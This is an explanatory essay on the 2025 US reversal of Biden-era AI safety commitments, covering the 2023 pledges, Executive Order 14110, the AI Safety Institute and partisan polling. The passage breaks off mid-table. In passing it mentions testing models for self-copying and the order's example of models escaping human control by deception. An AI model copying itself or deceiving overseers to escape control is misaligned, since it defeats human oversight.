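# The US retreat from AI safety commitments in 2025 and the part public opinion played in it

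## The commitments of 2023 and 2024, and the question their reversal raises

In the first half of 2025, the United States government retreated from commitments it had made under President Joe Biden to address the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). In February, his administration declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. In June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, dropping the word "safety". These three steps make up the US retreat from AI safety commitments. A commitment here means a government's public undertaking to act, or keep acting, on AI risk, whether by order, agency, declaration or law.

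The retreat took less than five months, although in surveys from the period majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said that AI worried them and that they wanted the government to regulate it. American presidents often undo the work of a predecessor from the other party, usually because the voters who elected them want it undone, but that reason seems to be missing here. A voter can favour regulation in general without favouring a particular executive order, and few voters will have read this one, so the polls and the policy do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a Republican president gave up the general kind of measures that most Republican voters said they wanted.

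Voters may have begun to divide by party over AI, and the administration may have followed its own side. Alternatively, leaders may have changed their priorities with little influence from voters. Which explanation is right affects how to make such commitments last. The remedy for divided voters is to keep AI from becoming a party issue. Broad public agreement offers little protection against a change in leaders' priorities, so supporters would need some way to bind the next administration. How far the commitments of 2023 and 2024 could bind anyone depended on their legal form.

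### The company pledges of July 2023

The first commitments came from industry. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight pledges, which it published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to red-team their models, or deliberately attack them to find flaws, and to check in particular whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, or copy itself. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine what a model produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The other pledges were to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on each major model, research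 bias and privacy, and use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the pledges mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so they applied to the companies' future models and not to existing ones such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2.

The law firm Jones Day (2023), in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, described the pledges as non-binding. Their text includes no penalty for a company that breaks them and no provision for an outside body to check compliance. The Biden administration called the pledges a first step and wrote that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but Congress had not yet written the legislation.

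These promises came from companies, so they fall outside the definition of a commitment given above, and no president could revoke them. They are relevant because the government built on them.

### The 2023 AI order

Three months later, Biden made part of the list mandatory. On 30 October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 AI order), a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for members of Congress, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities in its *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). Much of this was work for the government itself, such as guidelines, risk assessments and pilot projects. Section 4.2 affected private developers most directly.

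In that section of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Federal Register*, 2023), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that are highly skilled at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that could automate powerful cyberattacks, and models that could escape human control by deception.

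Such companies had to tell the government about three matters on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- how the models had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results.

A developer cannot easily know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order based its threshold on the amount of computation used in training, which a company can count. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its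 location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, communicated at more than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that capacity would take 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. It would take longer in practice because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

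Section 4.2 required developers to disclose information but not to obtain a licence, and it gave officials no power to stop the release of a model that had failed its tests.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the authority to demand the reports. The Act lets the President take steps to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. He may require reports and other information from any person, and inspect their records, as may be necessary or appropriate "in his discretion". An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that dealt with the companies.

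On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent system in the *Federal Register* notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies above the thresholds would notify the bureau every quarter of what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its detailed questions. The law firm Hinckley Allen, in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, warned that companies that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties. The rule would not bind anyone until the bureau issued a final version, which the firm expected in the coming months.

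Critics thought Biden's use of the Defense Production Act went beyond the statute. A brief for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours markets over regulation, argued that Congress had written the Act for national defence, narrowly defined, that earlier presidents had used it for concrete supply and production crises, and that Biden was stretching it into a general power to regulate AI. The bureau answered in its September notice that the Act expressly covers collecting information for studies of the industrial base. It argued that arms makers were already putting AI models into aircraft, sensors and security software, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable.

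The bureau seems to be right on the narrow point, since the Act's wording on information is very broad. The critics' case gets stronger as rules move from asking developers questions to telling them how to behave. The duty was insecure either way, because a court might have struck it down if the critics were right, and a president could end it by no longer using the power even if the bureau was right.

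The order also addressed cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations requiring American providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. As with the first statute he used, Congress had supplied the power and the President decided whether to apply it to AI.

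The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that a president may generally amend or revoke any earlier order, whoever issued it, and that Congress can also nullify the legal effect of some orders. A Congressional Research Service paper on changes of administration describes one policy that presidents reversed three times. Bill Clinton reversed his predecessor's order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Each acted within weeks of succeeding a president of the other party.

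Guidance and regulations issued under an executive order may stand after the order is revoked, until somebody withdraws them. Trump therefore followed the revocation with an order (Federal Register, 2025) directing his advisers to review all actions taken under Biden's order. The reporting duty was more vulnerable to revocation than most of those actions. Bloomberg Government, in *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), reported that the revocation immediately halted the key safety and transparency requirements for developers.

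### The AI Safety Institute and its agreements

Reports on safety tests are of limited use to a government that cannot judge them. In *At the Direction of President Biden*, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it would set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) for this work inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. AISI was to develop tests and guidelines for advanced models.

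Congress included $10 million specifically to set up the AISI in its spending law for the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. That gave the institute some recognition from the legislature, but much less than a charter fixing its name, mission and powers would have. The Commerce Department had created the AISI by administrative decision, so a later Secretary of Commerce could reshape it the same way.

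The AISI also could not compel developers to hand over their models, so it had to ask. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST described in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would study how to measure capabilities and risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. NIST presented the work as building on the 2023 AI order and the company pledges.

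Access before release was a real gain because testers could identify dangers before the public was exposed to them. But the memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They depended on the goodwill of two companies and the interest of whoever ran the Commerce Department.

In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce on national security testing with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, as NIST reported in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The members were to jointly build new tests and run red-teaming exercises on subjects such as nuclear, biological and cyber risks. The taskforce implemented a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, so it too depended on the executive branch alone.

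### The Bletchley declaration and the network of institutes

The Biden administration joined other governments in two undertakings. The first was an agreement among the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China (UK government, 2023). The British government announced it on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order, at the opening of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

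*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It states that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intentional or not, and singles out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country, including safety tests and more openness from developers.

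In the declaration, the governments "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve", but they set no deadlines, no ratification procedure and no consequences for a country that does not follow through. They also noted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. The declaration reads as a political statement, and a government that lost interest could stop acting on it or decline to sign the next one, without having to withdraw. The United States did the latter in Paris, so its refusal broke with the line begun at Bletchley without cancelling anything that Biden's officials had agreed there.

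The other commitment linked the new testing bodies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco on 21 November, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the Seoul statement its founding document in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (CSIS, 2024). The members came from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. They described their institutes as technical organizations. The U.S. Department of Commerce, which ran the launch with the State Department, listed a joint mission statement, more than $11 million for research on synthetic content and the results of a first joint testing exercise.

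The launch took place sixteen days after Trump won the presidential election. American officials added to the structure knowing that a different administration would decide its future.

### Why none of it needed Congress to undo

The undertakings of these two years differed in ambition, and they differed in who had the power to end them.

| Undertaking | Legal form | Who could end it | By what act |
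|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges, July 2023 | Voluntary statement | Each company, for itself | Ceasing to comply |
| Reporting duty in the 2023 AI order | Executive order that drew on the Defense Production Act | The President | A new executive order |
| AISI | Office within NIST | The Secretary of Commerce | An administrative reorganization |
| Testing agreements, August 2024 | Non-binding memoranda | The institute or the company | Withdrawal |
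| Bletchley declaration | Political declaration | Each government, for itself | Inaction, or refusal of a later text |
| Network of institutes | Statement of intent and mission statement | Each member, for itself | Ceasing to take part |

Only the reporting duty, imposed under the Defense Production Act, legally bound developers. The Act lets a president ask industry for information, but it does not require an AI company to report anything until he asks. Everything else depended on consent or on a department's internal organization.

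In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Congressional Research Service found that no federal law had established broad authority to regulate AI or prohibited its use. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills that mentioned AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defence bills. The most expansive of these laws, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, set up a coordinating office and committees and supported research.

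A statute imposing duties on developers would have been harder to remove. To repeal one, a president needs majorities in both houses, and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so legislators have to take a public position. An administration can still enforce a law weakly, and Congress can cut an agency's funding, but repeal requires a process that takes months and that opponents can block, rather than one person's signature. Similarly, Colorado's legislature passed an act on AI and consumer protection in May 2024, which no governor could cancel by decree.

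The commitments' weak legal form explains how the retreat could happen so fast, but not why anyone wanted it. Biden had signed two further orders in January 2025 that dealt with AI, one on data centres and energy and one on cybersecurity, and Trump could have revoked them just as easily. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, published by the law firm Wiley on 22 January, noted that both were still in force. The revocation was therefore selective, which raises the question of why the administration dropped some of Biden's AI policies and not others.

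### Sorting, polarization and elite cues

The elite here are the people who make policy or directly shape it: presidents, officials, legislators, party leaders, large donors and the heads of companies. Mass partisan sorting is the process by which ordinary voters' views on an issue come to line up with their party's. Voters may adopt their party's view or switch to a party that shares their own.

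Polarization is a stricter condition than sorting. The public is polarized on an issue when most supporters of one party take one side and most supporters of the other party take the opposite side. Sorting can lead to polarization, but it can also stop well short of it.

Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans favour a rule that AI companies must test their models before release. The partisan gap, which is the Democratic share minus the Republican share, is 20 percentage points. The parties differ, but the public is not polarized, because majorities of both favour the rule. Even a president who cared only about Republican voters would find more of them for the rule than against it.

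If support two years earlier had been 75% in both parties, the gap would have grown from nothing to 20 points. Voters would have sorted to a degree, but support in both parties would still be above half. If Republican support then fell to 45%, the gap would be 35 points and the public would have become polarized. The public can also be polarized when the gap is small. With 54% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans in favour, the gap is only 8 points, but the two parties' majorities are on opposite sides. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to polarization unless one also knows whether support in each party is above or below half.

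Question wording can also affect the gap between the parties. Because Republicans tend to dislike regulation in general, a question about whether the government should regulate AI "more" may divide the parties, while a question about safety tests for powerful models may not. A change in the gap is evidence of a shift in opinion only if pollsters asked the same question, or nearly the same one, both times.

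The last term, "elite cue", means a signal from a party's leaders to its voters about what position to take. Most people have little time for AI policy, and a voter who has never thought about reporting thresholds may reasonably trust the party's leading figures. When a president denounces a rule as a burden on American industry, some supporters who had no view the day before may come to oppose it. Division can spread this way from leaders to voters. A survey taken after such a speech would show a partisan gap, and a careless reader might conclude that the gap was why the president had acted.

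### What each account predicts

The claim to test is that the main threat to AI commitments comes from changes in the priorities of those in power, rather than from voters dividing along party lines. The two explanations differ most clearly in the order of events they imply.

If partisan sorting drove the retreat, voters should have divided by party before the retreat began. Polls from 2023 and 2024 should show Republican support for AI regulation falling relative to Democratic support, and the strong version of the account predicts that it fell below half before January 2025. Republican politicians would then have been following their voters when they turned against the 2023 AI order. They should also have mentioned AI to those voters often, since politicians who respond to public demand have good reason to advertise it.

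If elites drove the retreat, policy should have changed before public opinion did. Party leaders, donors or company heads would have changed their position while majorities in both parties still wanted regulation. Any wide division among voters should appear only after Republicans had heard the new position, and it might not appear at all. Policy could also change direction again without voters shifting first, if those in power came to see AI differently. Under the sorting account, a Republican administration should return to oversight only after its own voters had pressed for it.

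If polls in 2024 showed a Republican majority against AI regulation, that would be strong evidence against the elite account. Steady majorities for regulation in both parties through the first half of 2025 would be equally strong evidence against the sorting account, because voters would not yet have divided by party, so that division could not have caused the retreat.

But the order of events is limited evidence, and it can rule out a cause more easily than it can establish one. Leaders sometimes act on where they expect their voters to go, so public opinion can help cause a policy change even if the policy changes first. Polls of all Republicans may also miss a change among the activists and primary voters politicians listen to most.

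Another difficulty is the party-in-power effect: voters tend to trust government more, and worry less, when their own party holds the presidency. Some Republicans may have become less worried about AI after January 2025 simply because Trump was in office, without any cue about AI or a settled change of view. Such a shift would look like sorting in a survey but might vanish with the next change of president.

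Majorities can also hold a view without caring much about it. The salience of an issue is how much it weighs with voters when they decide how to vote, and where salience is low, a president can go against most of his own supporters with little political risk. The sorting account requires voters to have pressed for the retreat, while the elite account requires only that they did not resist it. Under the elite account, opinion still plays a part because voters do not care enough to resist. A fair test has to consider how much voters cared as well as which side they were on, beginning with the period before Trump returned to office.

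## Voters and party leaders before January 2025

In 2023 and 2024, most supporters of both parties wanted the government to regulate AI. The best single measurement is a survey of 5,410 adults by the non-partisan Pew Research Center from 12 to 18 August 2024. Pew recruits people by random sampling of home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more about too little government regulation of AI than too much.

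*To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) gave the overall result as 58% to 21%, but described the question as being about what the government had already done, when Pew had asked what people feared it would do. The answers therefore show what voters wanted from future policy, not what they thought of Biden's order.

In July 2023, Pew had asked 3,813 adults who had heard of ChatGPT a similar question about regulating chatbots. Pew Research Center (2023) found that 67% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough and 31% that it would go too far. According to Governing, 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats chose "too far", which leaves about six in ten Republicans more concerned that the government would not go far enough.

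Among people who took a side, the share who feared too little regulation rose from 68% in 2023 to 73% in 2024. Among all respondents it fell from 67% to 58%, but only 2% gave no answer in 2023, while about 21% took neither side in 2024. The 2023 question was about chatbots and the 2024 question was about AI in general, so neither comparison proves a change, but Republicans do not seem to have been turning against regulation.

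### How far the parties differed

Other pollsters asked about regulation more directly. YouGov did so in May 2023, a week after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged senators to regulate AI. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) reports a poll that September of 1,006 adults on whether they would support or oppose having a federal agency regulate the use of AI.

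The Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. The University of Maryland researchers gave voters a briefing on each proposal and arguments for and against it, which experts from both sides had reviewed, before asking for their views.

In late June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls, asked voters whether they preferred a "careful controlled approach" to AI or a race to build the most powerful systems (Tech Newsday, *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, 2024). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (2024) reports the results of a later institute poll on mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models and government certification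 of new ones.

| Date | Position | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Government should regulate AI somewhat or heavily | YouGov | 79% | 73% | 6 |
| September 2023 | A federal agency should regulate AI | Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| February 2024 | Congress should create a new federal agency for AI | Program for Public Consultation | 81% | 68% | 13 |
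| June 2024 | A careful approach is better than a race | Tech Newsday | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| August 2024 | Too little regulation is the greater worry | McClain and colleagues | 64% | 55% | 9 |
| By December 2024 | Government should mandate safety measures | NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights | 84% | 76% | 8 |

Every figure for both parties is above 50 percent. The gap between the parties ranges from 0 to 22 points and does not grow steadily over time, and question wording explains much of the variation. Republican support was lowest when a question mentioned only a federal agency and highest when it mentioned caution or safety.

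The Vanderbilt poll found the weakest Republican support, at 54%. This is hard to tell from an even split, because the margin of error was 3.5 points for the whole sample and must have been larger for Republicans alone. However, respondents could only support or oppose the agency, so some of the 46% of Republicans counted as opponents may have had no opinion. When YouGov asked about a federal regulator for the AI Policy Institute the same year and allowed people to be unsure, 56% were in favour, 14% were opposed and 30% were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

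The Maryland researchers also asked about powers close to those in the 2023 AI order. They found that 67% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care. In addition, 76% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats supported testing these programs before use. The order's reporting duty, by contrast, applied to the largest general-purpose models. The survey also found that 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats favoured an international agency with authority to inspect large AI projects, which went beyond anything Biden had agreed abroad.

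Majorities of these voters still favoured regulation after hearing the case against it and finding many of the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that rules would stifle innovation. This makes the result more reliable than a quick answer to an unfamiliar question, although the sample came from an online panel and was not random.

### Where Republican support was fragile

Some arguments could still divide the parties. In the Vanderbilt survey, 86% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported a dedicated team of government technology experts to improve public services and advise regulators on AI. Interviewers then presented the objection that government was already too big and should use private contractors, along with the reply that contractors charge high fees and serve their own interests. On this second question, 82% of Democrats but only 44% of Republicans supported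 in-house experts. The gap between the parties grew from 21 points to 38, and their majorities were now on opposite sides.

Unlike the first question, the second made people choose between government experts and contractors, so the "big government" argument may not explain the whole drop. It was also about the size of the government's staff, not limits on AI companies. Voters in the two parties largely agreed about the companies, and 67% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats favoured breaking up the big AI firms. Still, a Republican leader who attacked an AI policy as government overreach could expect many of his voters to listen.

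Democrats and Republicans had split over particular uses of AI well before Trump had a position on AI safety. AllSides' *Here's Where Republicans and Democrats Agree on Artificial Intelligence* cites 2022 Pew figures on driverless cars, which show that the public was polarized, in the sense used here, over their regulation: 69% of Democrats thought the government would not go far enough, while 59% of Republicans thought it would go too far.

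Republicans were more willing than Democrats to restrict companies when the purpose was national security. TIME reported that in the institute's June 2024 poll, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China.

Republicans were at least as worried about AI as Democrats. The Hill reported that 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI*, the progressive polling group Data for Progress found that 58% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats wanted the country to slow AI progress, even if that meant some loss of growth and competitiveness.

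Republicans trusted the government to regulate AI less than Democrats did. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in its ability to do so effectively, according to the Pew Research Center. The difference may be partly because Biden, a Democrat, was president. A Republican could want rules for AI and still doubt that Biden's officials would write good ones.

### What voters thought of the order itself

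Soon after Biden signed the 2023 AI order, the AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's...* reported that 69% of 1,132 registered voters supported the order and 15% opposed it. Among Republicans, 64% supported it. The institute is an advocacy group with an interest in such a result, and it drew its sample from online panels.

However, the commercial pollster Ipsos found much the same in November 2023 when it asked about the order's contents. *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* reported that more than 70% of each party supported developing standards to test that AI systems are safe. Similar shares supported working with other nations on responsible AI, which Biden's officials had just begun to do at Bletchley. The parties differed on spending, with 60% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supporting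 more federal money for AI research.

The AI Policy Institute polled nearly 1,000 people in mid-July 2024. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reported that 43% of the Republicans polled wanted the order repealed, 20 points more than among Democrats.

The same poll offered three options for a second Trump term: the strictest possible rules, removing barriers while adding rules to make AI safe, or removing all regulation. Among people who intended to vote for Trump, 31% chose the strictest rules, 44% chose the middle option, and only 3% wanted to remove all regulation. Among Biden's voters, the figures were 30%, 35% and 5%. Trump's voters thus supported safety rules at least as much as Biden's did, but Republicans were much more willing to scrap the rules Biden had signed.

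The 20-point difference probably reflects attitudes to Biden and Trump more than attitudes to AI safety. The simplest explanation is that the repeal question mentioned a president, while the policy question did not ask people to judge his work. Some Republicans may have objected to particular parts of the order, but few will have read it.

### How repeal became Republican policy

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it and to ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens on Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). He gave censorship as his reason and did not argue in that passage that AI was safe or that testing it was a mistake.

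The Republican Party adopted the promise seven months later in its new platform. The Republican National Committee's Executive Committee approved the platform on 8 July 2024 and convention delegates adopted it on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The party promised to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" and to support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead (quoted in Defense One, 2024).

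The platform therefore gave an economic reason and a cultural one, but did not say which provisions it objected to. The cultural complaint reflected a wider concern among Trump's allies, including Elon Musk, about "woke AI" chatbots with liberal biases. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* pointed out that the order did not restrict free speech. The order did tell agencies to guard against AI that reproduced inequities or caused new kinds of discrimination, which is most likely what the platform meant by leftwing ideas.

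The economic complaint fits the reporting requirement better. But the requirement did not limit what companies could build, so the claim that it hindered innovation needed more support than the platform gave.

Some conservatives objected more to Biden's use of an executive order than to its aims. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organization, called the platform line a backlash against Biden's attempt to "go at it alone" through an executive order, in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. On this view, a Republican could reject the order and still accept AI legislation from Congress, though the platform did not propose any.

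Technology investors had a more direct interest in repeal. In early July, after Biden's poor debate performance, Albergotti (2024) called leading figures in the industry to ask how they were preparing for a second Trump term. By the end of the month, Musk and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had endorsed Trump (Fortune, 2024). Andreessen complained that summer that the United States would "deliberately hamstring" itself through onerous regulation while China pressed ahead.

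The industry was divided. Musk had called for a moratorium on advanced AI development in 2023. Robertson wrote that other wealthy donors were waiting to see whether Vice President Kamala Harris would be friendlier to the industry than Biden. One described her as a potential "reset" between Silicon Valley and the Democrats.

JD Vance, Trump's running mate, only partly agreed with the investors. He defended open models, whose weights anyone can download, as the best protection against left-wing bias, and dismissed their risks. But he praised Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, for her antitrust action against big AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39* concluded that he was against "Big Tech" rather than for deregulating AI in general. In the July poll, only 31% of Trump's supporters agreed with his case for open models.

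### Republicans who took a different line

Trump's promise did not reflect the views of every Republican in office. In the Senate, Mike Rounds and Todd Young had worked with the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich on a road map for AI legislation, published in May 2024. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed requiring developers of powerful models to get a licence, which went further than anything in Biden's order. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, told reporters in January 2025 that the order had built on themes from Trump's first term that members of both parties in Congress had repeated since.

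Local officials were also moving towards regulation. In surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, Democrats supported regulating AI more strongly and consistently than Republicans did, but Republican officials shifted noticeably towards majority support between the two years, while ChatGPT was making AI a familiar subject. Local officials do not set federal policy, but they resemble national politicians more than ordinary voters do in their political interest and experience, so a general Republican turn against AI regulation should have been visible among them.

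Even the convention delegates who adopted the platform had mixed views about AI. Broadband Breakfast's *GOP Base Remains Skeptical Toward AI* (2024), reported from the Milwaukee convention, described delegates who wanted a second Trump administration to consider privacy, misinformation and effects on workers. A reporter's conversations are not a representative survey, but they suggest that at least some of the activists whom national polls can miss also wanted AI policy to address risks.

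The division among leaders was thus between Trump and the Democrats over Biden's order. Republican officials had not agreed on a position against regulating AI. Trump's view mattered most because, as president, he could revoke the order by himself.

### Whether leaders or voters divided first

Trump promised to repeal the order in December 2023, when the available polls showed majorities of Republicans in favour of it and most of its contents. The first sign of a wide partisan gap among voters over the order comes from July 2024, after he had campaigned on repeal for seven months and just after the party had added it to the platform. Party leaders therefore probably divided over the order before voters did. The public was still not polarized over regulation in general when Pew asked in August.

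The evidence that voters supported regulation is fairly strong, because pollsters with different methods and interests found majorities for it in both parties. How Republican opinion of the order changed is less certain. The evidence comes mainly from two polls by one advocacy group, one asking about support for the order and the other about repealing it. In the 2023 poll, 64% of Republicans supported the order, so at most 36% opposed it. In 2024, 43% favoured repeal, which suggests that opposition had grown, but the difference is small enough that changes in wording and sampling might account for it.

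The sequence also does not prove that Republicans were following Trump. The parties differed from the start. In the first poll, support for the order among Republicans and independents was below the national figure, so Democratic support must have been above it. In the Vanderbilt survey, conducted before the order was issued, the parties were already 22 points apart on a federal regulator. Trump may have judged that his voters would come to dislike anything Biden had signed, in which case he was anticipating their views as well as shaping them.

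He had little reason to fear a backlash from the Republicans who disagreed. In July 2024, Fortune observed that AI had become a popular topic of conversation but was not yet a top concern for voters. TIME described the promise to repeal the order as "buried" in the platform among positions on abortion, immigration and crime.

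## January 2025: the AI executive order is revoked

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump kept his promise to repeal Biden's 2023 AI order. The order he signed to do so covered dozens of other subjects and gave no specific reason for repealing the AI order. Three days later he signed another order, on AI alone, setting a new policy and telling officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order.

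### One entry in a list of 78

In the first order, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", Trump revoked 67 of Biden's executive orders and 11 of his presidential memoranda, 78 actions in all. Some accounts mention only the 67 orders, but Trump gave the total as 78 in a follow-up order that March, which Ballotpedia's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* reproduces.

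The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked the 2023 AI order, listing it between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump began by accusing the Biden administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", and gave diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy as examples. The text mentions artificial intelligence only in the title of the 2023 order, and the government's subject index for the document includes climate change and diversity but not AI.

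The instructions for carrying out the revocations were also mostly about matters other than AI. Trump told agency heads to stop implementing "radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 actions, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

Trump also gave his National Security Advisor 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. One of those under review, the memorandum on AI that had led to the AISI's testing taskforce, stayed in place for the time being.

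Companies could not tell from this order what would come next. The Conference Board, a business research group, noted that it was unclear whether a new order on AI would follow. It also noted that Trump's team had signalled the repeal during the transition because they were concerned that Biden's order stifled innovation.

### A policy of dominance

Trump issued a new order, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), on 23 January. He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He added that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The text mentions safety only in the title of Biden's order.

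Trump gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan for achieving dominance in AI. He also told them to start reviewing all agency actions taken under the 2023 AI order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action the advisers found to conflict with the new policy or stand in its way, as far as the law allowed. If that took time, the agencies were to grant any exemptions they could in the meantime.

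The advisers therefore had to judge Biden's measures by whether they hindered American dominance, and a measure that reduced a serious danger could still fail. But Trump had listed national security among the policy's purposes, which gave an argument to officials who wanted to keep testing whether models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The White House published its reasons for the revocation the same day. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) said that Biden's order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and that its "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. It did not identify any of these requirements.

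Trump revoked Biden's order through his order of 20 January, as he told Congress in a letter of 17 March, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The fact sheet credited the order of 23 January instead, and Trump later did the same. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order from that December, he wrote that he had used the January AI order to end "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". The administration gave its detailed reasons three days after the revocation.

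Developers only had to supply information. The complaint about burdens is more convincing for companies that sold AI to the government, because Biden's officials had set new conditions for federal purchases.

### What ended and what survived

The revocation did not undo finished work or repeal any law, so its effects varied across the 2023 AI order and related work.

| Part | State on 20 January 2025 | Immediate effect |
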